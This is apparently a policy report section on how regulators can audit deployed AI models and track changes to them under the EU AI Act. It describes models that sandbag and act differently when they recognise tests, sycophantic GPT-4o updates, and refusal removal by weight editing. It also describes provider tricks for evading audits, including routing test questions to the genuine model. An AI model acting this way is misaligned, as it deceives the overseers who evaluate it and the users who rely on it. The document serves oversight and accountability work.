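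Further training was more useful than that score suggests. It brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it also improved some honest ones, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A regulator may not need that proof to judge how dangerous a model could be. She needs to see the model's best performance, and training is the most reliable way to get it. The game had one team of auditors and few models, so the exact scores matter less than the auditors' difficulty in telling sandbagging models from honest ones.

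### How realistic a planted fault is

Researchers plant faults in models because they need to know what there is to find, but a planted fault may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model. A fault that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that crude planting can distort the results in other ways. Some published test models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for their reasons got none. The researchers retrained 80 of these models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. One white-box tool improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. The results of a test of auditing tools therefore depend partly on how carefully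 the test models were built.

Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in medical models. One model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third favoured low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 versions of the models. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but one worsened its results on the age bias.

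Without access to model internals, the auditor did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). An inspector should read the reasoning traces before pressing for access to activations. Once she suspects a bias, she can test for it with paired cases, as with loan applicants.

### What to request for each question

The experiments allow more specific requests than the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, although the quantities are rough guides.

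| Question | What to request | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Do decisions differ between groups? | Bulk queries, and real outcomes if the fairness measure depends on them | About 770 queries per group for a margin of 0.05 |
| Are the returned answers genuine? | Raw scores and hidden layers, including the first, or a way to rerun the model | About 100 queries; more added little |
| Does the model tell a particular kind of lie? | Word probabilities, one hidden layer and labelled examples of that kind of lie | A few hundred transcripts, plus separate ones for checking |
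| Does it have a fault nobody has described? | Reasoning traces, training data, an interface that accepts raw text, then internals | Enough time to follow up leads |
| Is it hiding an ability? | Permission to fine-tune a copy on the company's machines | A few correct examples of each task |

For any of these questions, the inspector should also ask for the real system prompt and tool settings. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its tests became much harder to tell from real use, and their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests had not obviously been misleading in this case, but they could be for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

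The table also helps an authority judge a company's counter-offer. If a bank refuses to hand over its credit model's weights but offers unlimited queries, a supervisor measuring a gap between groups can accept and avoid a dispute over trade secrets. She should refuse if she suspects the bank of swapping answers, because no number of bare decisions would reveal the swap. When an inspector is looking for lies, extra transcripts can partly make up for the withheld access, but how well depends on the model. The AI Office could ask for a small trial with one hidden layer before deciding whether to insist on more.

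## Checking that the inspected model is the one in use

Whatever access an inspector gets, she examines the model that the company provides. Her findings apply to the bank's customers only if they get the same model.

The model a regulator inspects often differs from the one in use because the company has released a new version, as happened while the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5. A company may also serve a compressed copy. One compression method, *quantization*, stores each weight with fewer bits, for example by rounding it to one of 256 values, which takes 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the model needs, and the answers stay similar but not identical. Even if the weights are the same, customers may get a different system prompt or filter from the one the inspector saw.

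With routing, a program sends some requests to another model, perhaps only when the service is busy. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists less obvious ways to save computation, such as skipping some of the model's layers, cutting off the start of a long conversation, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. A customer can rarely detect any of this from one reply.

These changes can be innocent. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that a provider may reroute requests just to balance its load. They also describe a deliberate version, in which the provider's software detects likely test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The bank in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues had the same aim, but it swapped single answers rather than rerouting whole questions.

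### The Volkswagen precedent

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose engine software could recognise an official emissions test. During the test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on the road.

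Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a gamed test, along with a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on CaffeineMark, a software speed test. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, which matters for AI because an inspector who compared the two copies would have found them identical.

An AI provider can put such a trick in the routing software, where a check on what the service runs may expose it. But a model can also behave differently when it detects a test. An identity check won't help then, because customers are getting the inspected model. The remedy, which worked on Volkswagen, is to measure under conditions that don't look like a test.

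### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider with a trusted copy of the model can compare its answers with the live service's without the provider's help. She sends the same prompts to both, with the same settings. A model's output is partly random, so one pair of answers proves little, and she has to judge whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave this problem its name and compared several tests for it. Their best test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same word or word fragment. Let S_RR be the average count for two reference answers, S_LL for two live answers, and S_RL for one of each. The distance between the sources is:

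D = S_RR + S_LL − 2 × S_RL

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average. If pairs with one answer from each source also agree at 12, D is 0. If they agree at only 9, D is 6. To check whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can randomly split all the answers into two groups, recalculate D, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a D of 6 or more, she concludes that the sources differ. With this threshold, a service that is using the inspected model will still fail about one test in twenty.

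In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test compared 250 answers from each source, ten for each of 25 Wikipedia prompts. Its median *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across compressed and watermarked versions of five models. The test was much weaker against the mildest compression, from 32 bits to 16. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were encyclopaedia text. A regulator could use the test to look for an undisclosed modification as well as a swapped model.

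Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some services' answers differed about as much as a different model's would have. Perplexity's services failed every test, while those of Together AI, which the paper discloses Liang co-founded, passed every test. Each audit cost a dollar or less. A failed test does not prove that a provider swapped the model, because a badly implemented setting can also change the answers.

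A provider can make the test easier to pass by mixing answers from the inspected model with answers from a substitute. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy, the same kind of test did no better than chance. On smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed copy. That is much worse than Gao and colleagues' median, so a regulator should measure the test's power on the model in question before relying on a pass.

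Simpler checks fail more easily. Asking a model to identify itself often reveals its developer but not its size or compression, and a line in the system prompt can make it give another model's name. Benchmark scores barely change when a model is compressed. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Word probabilities give a stronger signal, but a provider can stop supplying them.

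Later tests deal with some of these weaknesses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt and works on ordinary users' questions, which makes the audit harder to recognise. *API-TAIL* (2026), designed to catch partial substitution, scores 200 answers on a local copy of the claimed model and counts those that the model would have been very unlikely to write. With 10% of answers substituted, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of rerouted requests if the substitute is in its library of known models. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses, so it would suit an assistant that can block cards.

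The worst known cases of model substitution involve resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that substitution was widespread. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open-weight model.

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model. A regulator can get around this by running the inspected weights on the company's isolated machines and recording the answers.

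### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same fingerprint. Hashing is practical even for large models, since a two-terabyte file takes about 33 minutes to hash at one gigabyte per second.

Comparing fingerprints shows only whether two models are identical. An 8-bit copy has a completely different fingerprint from the 16-bit original, and so does an unrelated model, so the regulator can't tell from a mismatch which of the two she has found. She can require the company to register every version it serves, along with the program that made it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses such a program to convert published weights into the form the system serves. Anyone with the published weights can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

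A fingerprint only identifies a file, so a company can show the right file on its disk while running a different one on its chips. Researchers have therefore also fingerprinted the model's calculations. With *TOPLOC*, a 2025 method, the provider keeps 258 bytes of evidence from the model's activations for every 32 tokens (word fragments) it generates. A checker who has the model's weights can then recompute the activations and compare them with this evidence. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.

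In other methods, which *DiFR* (2025) contrasts with purely statistical tests, the checker uses the provider's *seed*, the number that determines the model's random choices. Song objects that customers of a closed model don't have the weights, the full prompt or the seed. This objection is much weaker for a regulator with legal powers, who could obtain all three.

### Attestation by secure hardware

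Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. As the server starts, the hardware records fingerprints of the software it loads, and that software can do the same for the weights. The regulator sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs the number and the fingerprints with a secret key from the manufacturer. The regulator then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its own fingerprints of the inspected version. The random number stops the company from reusing an old report.

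Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a Llama model with 8 billion weights running on one Nvidia H100 chip. With a single user, the server produced 15% less text per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, the loss was under 3%. Their test did not cover the traffic between chips that larger models need.

Attestation replaces trust in the AI company with trust in the chip manufacturer. Song adds that it works only on particular chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The AI company also has physical possession of the machines, so it could tamper with them. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which taps a server processor's memory with equipment costing less than $1,000 and extracts signing keys that can be used to forge attestation reports.

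A company could also run the inspected model on one server for the regulator and serve the public a different model from other servers. To prevent this, the attested machine has to hold the key that encrypts each customer's connection, so that the customer's software can check which machine it is connected to. A program's fingerprint is useful only if someone has examined the program.

AI companies have their own reasons to install this hardware. Anthropic has described "confidential inference" as a way to protect users' data and its own model weights. Under this approach, only servers verified as trustworthy can read the data. A regulator could reuse much of this equipment.

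### Proofs of the computation

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. The AI company first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint that ties the company to specific weights without disclosing them. It can then supply with each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The checker can verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware.

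The obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof. In 2022, a proof for one prediction by a small image classifier took 41 minutes. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an older system called zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for one run of a language model with 7 billion weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights that uses 16 billion of them for each word fragment. Solberg's Sable, released the same month, takes 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 fragments on a model with 32 billion weights.

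| Check | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality test (Gao and colleagues) | Llama, 70 billion weights | Under $1 per audit |
| Test for partial substitution (*API-TAIL*) | Gemma, 31 billion | Under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes of chip time |
| Fingerprint of the weights file | No practical limit | About half an hour for two terabytes |
| Hardware attestation (Cai and colleagues) | Llama, 8 billion | Under 3% less output on a busy server |
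| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 71 to 93 times the time to process the same text normally |
| Sable | Qwen, 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal processing, or 6.4 cents per 4,096 fragments |

The two multiples in the last rows have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. The systems also prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks a single word fragment per proof, and it does not check the random choice of words. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. This comparison comes from Solberg, who built Sable but also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and with hiding the weights. Sable does not hide them, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

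Both systems prove answers from a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary chips round fractions in ways that vary with the workload. For Sable's main test model, this version's top-ranked next text fragment matched the original's at 86% of positions. A company that wants to prove its answers has to serve the whole-number version, so an inspector should test that version rather than the original.

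Song's design avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. If half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 20 random samples all miss it is about one in a million. The strictest mode uses 315 samples, because a dishonest provider could keep retrying until it got a lucky selection. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. A less strict proof, with 153 samples, took 450 seconds of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

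### One service and one fingerprint

Suppose a regulator has inspected the model behind a bank's assistant, version M-4.1, and kept the fingerprint of its weights, 9f3c. A year later she wants to know which model the assistant is running. Every line of the bank's logs contains "M-4.1 (fingerprint 9f3c)", but the software was set to write that text, so the logs don't prove that the assistant still runs the model she inspected.

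She opens ordinary customer accounts and asks 25 routine questions ten times each over several weeks. On an isolated machine at the AI company, she checks that the weights file has the fingerprint 9f3c, then runs the model on the same questions with the bank's current system prompt and documents. If the two sets of answers differ, the cause could be the weights, the prompt, the documents, a filter or the sampling settings. She can narrow this down by repeating the test through the AI company's own interface with a prompt she wrote. If the answers now match, the difference probably comes from the bank's part of the system, provided the bank's requests go to the same servers.

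If the regulator finds no difference the first time, she can be fairly confident that nobody has replaced the model outright, but she can't rule out that the company sends one request in ten to another model. To detect this, she could demand signed hardware reports from every server, or proofs for replies that she picks at random after receiving them. If 10% of replies come from another model, the chance that 44 random replies include none of them is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. At Sable's price, 44 proofs of 4,096 fragments each would cost less than $3. Proofs would cost more for a frontier model, and the company would already have to be serving the whole-number version. But cost is mainly an obstacle to proving every reply, which a regulator doesn't need.

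### What a matching fingerprint leaves out

Suppose every check succeeds and the weights on every server have the fingerprint 9f3c. In April the bank adds a sentence to its system prompt: "Do not mention fee refunds unless the customer asks for one." The model stops telling customers about refunds they are entitled to. The weights have not changed, so their fingerprint still matches. A proof would also succeed, since the model produced the reply from the text it received, including the new sentence.

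For the same reason, the regulator also needs a fingerprint for each of the filter, the retrieved documents and the tool permissions. Song's commitment partly meets this need, because it covers hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words as well as the weights. It leaves out separate filter models, which would need their own commitments, and it can't show whether the results that tools return are true. The checker would also learn only that the prompt was the committed one, not what instructions it contained, so somebody with the authority to read the prompt has to do so at least once.

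The AI company can attest to its weights and servers, but only the bank can attest to its document search, so the regulator has to collect evidence from both. She can require the weights and tool permissions to match exactly what she inspected. The bank's documents change so often that the same check would raise an alarm every morning, so dated copies of them are more useful.

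## Who may change a deployed model

The bank didn't need anyone's permission to tell its assistant not to mention refunds. An employee with the right password can rewrite a system prompt in a minute. Changing the weights requires chips, training data and a copy of the model, and often only the AI company has all three.

In *Governing the Digital Society*, Ferrari lists who can change each layer of a generative model and why they would want to. The last three rows of this table, which are not in his list, cover the serving stack, the part a bank can change most easily.

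| Layer | Who can change it | Reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, before training | Less bias and harmful output; data protection law |
| Fine-tuning data | Whoever fine-tunes the model | Control over the trained model's behaviour; data protection law |
| Architecture | The developer, before training; users of models they can train | Smaller size, shorter training, less energy |
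| Trained weights | The developer; users who train from scratch | "No reason to modify" |
| Scripts for training and output | The developer; users who train from scratch | Control over retraining and output |
| System prompt and documents | The AI company and the bank | New rules, prices or tone |
| Filters | The AI company and the bank | Blocking more or fewer replies |
| Tool permissions | The bank | Letting the assistant do more or less |

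Ferrari regards weights as the end result of training and argues that nobody should adjust them by hand, because this would probably make the model worse. He is right about typing new numbers into the file, but new fine-tuning data has no effect until further training changes the weights. All his reasons for changing the data are therefore also reasons for changing the weights.

Companies now routinely change the weights of finished models by training them further on users' ratings, compressing them to save memory, or merging several models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat compression and merging as ordinary steps in a model's development.

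Researchers have also learned to edit weights directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered one layer of a GPT model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single pattern in each model's activations. When they edited the weights to suppress that pattern, the models answered harmful requests and lost little ability elsewhere. Removing refusals is the change that should worry a regulator most, and the phrase "no reason to modify" does not account for it.

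### The AI company updates its model

Suppose the AI company trains the bank's model, M-4.1, a little further in May and releases the result as M-4.2. The bank's customers get different answers, but legally it is still the same model. According to the European Commission (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities and includes everything the provider does afterwards. The AI company remains responsible for the model and must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

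According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, when a provider changed its own model using more than a third of the original training compute, an earlier draft of the guidelines would usually have treated the result as a distinct new model. The final guidelines apply the one-third test only to other companies, so a provider can transform its model's behaviour without it ever counting as a new one. A new model would have needed its own set of documents, which an official could have compared with the old set, though the Commission can reply that the provider already has all the duties. The final rule may also help a company that wants one training-data summary to cover several products, as OpenAI might for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol if both came from the same large training run.

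### The bank edits the system prompt

When the bank adds its sentence about refunds in June, it is already the provider of the assistant, and the edit does not make it the provider of the model. Consumer law may forbid hiding refunds from customers, but the AI Act does not require anyone to reassess the assistant, because answering questions about fees is not a high-risk use.

If a bank's prompt tells an AI assistant to ask for applicants' income and recommend who should get a loan, the assistant's intended purpose becomes assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the model's weights stay the same.

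Lawyers disagree about how little use makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company becomes one as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few job candidates, even if a person checks the results. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, finds the law less clear when staff use a general assistant to summarise or compare CVs. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, which might cover summarising CVs but is unlikely to cover ranking them.

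Hacker and Holweg also think that a company can become a model's provider just by putting its name on the model. They would treat "PromptCompany-GPT" as the company's own model, but not "UnicornGPT", because an invented name doesn't suggest that the company helped develop it. The European Commission treats a company that builds a product on someone else's model as the provider of the system, but not normally of the model. That seems the better reading for a bank whose customers want to know whose assistant they are using.

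### When a change is substantial

Article 3(23) sets three conditions for a change to an already high-risk system to count as a *substantial modification*. The change must come after release. The provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

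Anyone who makes such a change becomes the system's provider under Article 25(1)(b). Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. But under the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE uses to interpret the Act, a company doesn't have to repeat tests of anything the change doesn't affect.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos. Those changes are probably substantial if nobody assessed them in advance. Other changes are harder to classify:

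- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

For all of these, whether a new assessment is needed depends largely on what the vendor anticipated in its first one. A vendor that describes future changes broadly has more work at the start but fewer new assessments later. Companies have little official help in deciding which changes need a new assessment. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 only one of the European standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

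CERRE wants the AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not count, and to exclude routine updates. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to its project, and they would benefit from a narrow definition. But a very broad definition would also create a safety risk, because a company might put off fixing a fault to avoid another assessment.

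### A third company fine-tunes the model

In September a software company licenses a copy of M-4.1, fine-tunes it on old loan files and sells the result to lenders. The company is now the provider of a high-risk system because the system is intended for use in lending. Separately, it may have become the provider of a general-purpose model, a role that has its own duties. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a distinct group, but the Act does not specify when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a general-purpose model.

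Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose the AI company used 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train M-4.1. The threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common estimate of training compute is:

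operations = 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments processed

If M-4.1 has 200 billion weights, its original training covered about 8.3 trillion fragments. The software company trains it on 50,000 loan files of 2,000 fragments each, in three passes, for a total of 300 million fragments. The bank then fine-tunes it on 5,000 customer exchanges of 400 fragments each, also in three passes, for a total of 6 million.

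| Change to M-4.1 | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | None | 0% |
| Bank's fine-tuning on 5,000 exchanges | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0002% |
| Software company's fine-tuning on 50,000 loan files | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% |
| Further training on 3 trillion fragments | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 108% |

The software company would need more than 9,000 times as much training to become the provider of a model. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It chose a fraction over a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. A fixed limit would therefore have been stricter for companies that modify large models.

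A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took has to use a fixed threshold: 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations. M-4.1 took slightly less, so its fixed threshold would be the lower one, a hundred times below the threshold based on its actual compute. Even the lower threshold is about 90 times what the software company used. But if a company planned a much larger modification, whether it became a provider could depend on whether the AI company disclosed how much compute M-4.1 took.

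A modifier that exceeds the threshold needs to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must meet the full safety duties and notify the Commission.

The result may be different if the software company fine-tunes M-4.1 over the internet and never receives the weights. The Commission decides case by case who modified a model, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. If it decides that the AI company made the change, the fine-tuned version could be a later stage of that company's own model.

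### Getting help from the original provider

The software company needs information about M-4.1 to show that its loan system meets the high-risk requirements. Article 25(2) requires the original provider of an AI system to cooperate with a company that takes over as provider, by supplying information and reasonable technical access. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that there is no such exception in Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what help they will give. It is unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses still has to help a customer that ignores the ban.

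The Act does not clearly require companies in the chain to tell each other about changes either. If the AI company replaces M-4.1 with M-4.2, the software company may learn of it only when loan decisions start to look different. The software company should therefore insist on advance notice in its contract.

Hacker and Holweg suggest running the same input through the original and the modified model when something goes wrong. If M-4.1 treats an older applicant fairly and the fine-tuned version does not, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. This comparison only works if someone has kept the original model. It can also mislead when both companies contributed to the problem, for example if M-4.1 had a slight bias that the loan files made worse. The Product Liability Directive has separate rules on liability for the resulting harm.

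### Small changes with large effects

The computing power used to fine-tune a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with most harmful requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. Their dataset had about as many examples as the bank's harmless collection of customer exchanges.

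Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech to make a chatbot. A chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the rules for those systems don't apply. If the organisation isn't a model provider either, nobody has to assess the chatbot's risks. Hacker and Holweg argue that the Act should cover such modifiers, but the one-third test would almost certainly exclude this one. They propose instead a compute threshold combined with *consequence scanning*, an assessment of whether the change introduces a risk or makes an existing one worse.

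Because its threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that the hateful chatbot differs significantly from the original. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider should plan for smaller modifications. An AI company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can plan for these by screening customers' data and testing the resulting models. A company that has published its model's weights can foresee that people will remove the safeguards, but it can't stop them.

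The advantage of the computing-power threshold is that a small company can check in five minutes whether it applies. Consequence scanning would take more time and leave thousands of people who make harmless changes less certain of their legal position. The Commission could keep most of that certainty by adding one exception, under which anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and offers the result to others becomes the modified model's provider, however little computing power they used.

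### When an agent adapts in use

So far, a person has decided to make each change, but an agent may also keep notes on earlier tasks and use them in later ones. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions adapting after deployment, and Nannini and colleagues read this as covering such memory. On their reading, adaptation alone doesn't make an agent a modified system.

Recital 128 of the EU AI Act exempts systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them.

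Suppose the loan system is an agent that writes itself a note after every case. In spring it notes that freelancers often send incomplete papers. By autumn it asks freelancers for twice as many documents as other applicants, and many give up. Its weights, prompt and code have not changed. If the software company had planned only for notes about file formats, this looks like an unforeseen change that affects compliance, and so a substantial modification. But Article 25 assigns responsibility to whoever makes the modification, and no person made this one. The software company is the most sensible party to hold responsible, because it gave the agent a memory and could have limited it.

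Inspectors can measure this kind of drift by giving the same applications to the working agent and to a copy with an empty memory, then comparing the decisions. The software company has to keep dated copies of the notes, or nobody will be able to tell when the change began.

An agent can also enter a high-risk field without anyone assigning it there. An office assistant asked to "sort out the vacancy" might start ranking applicants. CERRE doubts that Article 25(1)(c) fits such a case, because nobody deliberately changed the system's purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would bring the office assistant within the rules but leave open whether its maker or the employer has to comply with them.

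### Grok and GPT-4o in 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, including some about baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning without authorisation and had circumvented its review process. In the first such case, in February, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident xAI started publishing Grok's prompts, promised stricter reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

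These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July. According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the bot restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. They stayed active for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, so an inspector comparing fingerprints of the weights would have found nothing wrong.

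OpenAI's failure that spring did involve the weights. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had not announced the change in detail because it expected the effect to be subtle. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

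OpenAI could undo the damage quickly because it had kept the old weights and controlled the servers. Authorities that order a withdrawal can't assume either condition holds, especially with an open-weight model.

None of these changes would have made anyone a new provider under the EU rules, because xAI and OpenAI were changing their own products and neither chatbot was a high-risk system. Since August 2025, providers of models classed as posing systemic risk have had to keep assessing that risk, but this duty doesn't require them to announce an update or get approval for it.

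The trial of the GPT-4o update on a small group raises another legal problem. The Act exempts testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. CERRE finds it uncertain whether a trial inside a product already on sale counts as research or as a release of the new version. In either case, users may act on a flattering reply.

OpenAI later said that several of the changes in its update had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery when combined. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates to a high-risk system has added up to a substantial modification. The same check would be useful for chatbots. It should compare the current version with the one last assessed, since comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss gradual change.

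### Change plans for medical devices

American device regulators have a way to approve some updates before anyone makes them. A manufacturer normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

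- A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of an intensive-care alarm that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. Suppose the approved version catches 90% of emergencies and raises six false alarms per bed per day. The manufacturer plans to retrain it twice a year to reduce the false alarms. Under the protocol, a new version must still catch at least 90% of emergencies overall and at least 87% among patients over 75, measured on records the manufacturer never uses for training.

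The first retrained version catches 91% of emergencies overall and 88% among the over-75s, with four false alarms a day. The manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA. The next version cuts false alarms to three a day but catches only 82% of emergencies among the over-75s, so the manufacturer has to keep the old one. The manufacturer later develops a version that predicts emergencies 15 minutes ahead. Advance prediction is a new medical claim outside the plan, so this version needs a new application however accurate it is.

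The test records have to include enough cases to support these decisions. With only 50 emergencies among the over-75s, a result of 88% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below 87%. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 450 emergencies in that age group.

One early plan was for Caption Guidance, software authorised in February 2020 that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had an authorised plan. Plans are optional, and a manufacturer that rarely updates its model gains little from preparing one.

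### Software updates in cars

Car regulators approve the manufacturer's procedure for making updates. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must record the software versions in each type of vehicle, protect updates against tampering, and check before each release whether the update affects anything the authorities approved, such as the steering or brakes.

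If a software update affects a car's approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. An update to the music player can go out without this step. Software that matters for approval can have an identification number, which changes when an update requires a new or extended approval. An inspector can read this number through the car's standard diagnostic port. For over-the-air updates, the manufacturer must tell the owner what will change. If the installation fails, the car has to return to the previous version or to a safe state.

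### Could general-purpose models have change plans?

A plan works for the intensive-care alarm because its manufacturer can define a good update in advance. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such baseline because nobody has assessed them for one particular purpose. A full plan for M-4.1 would need limits for overdraft questions, homework, computer code and thousands of uses the AI company doesn't know about.

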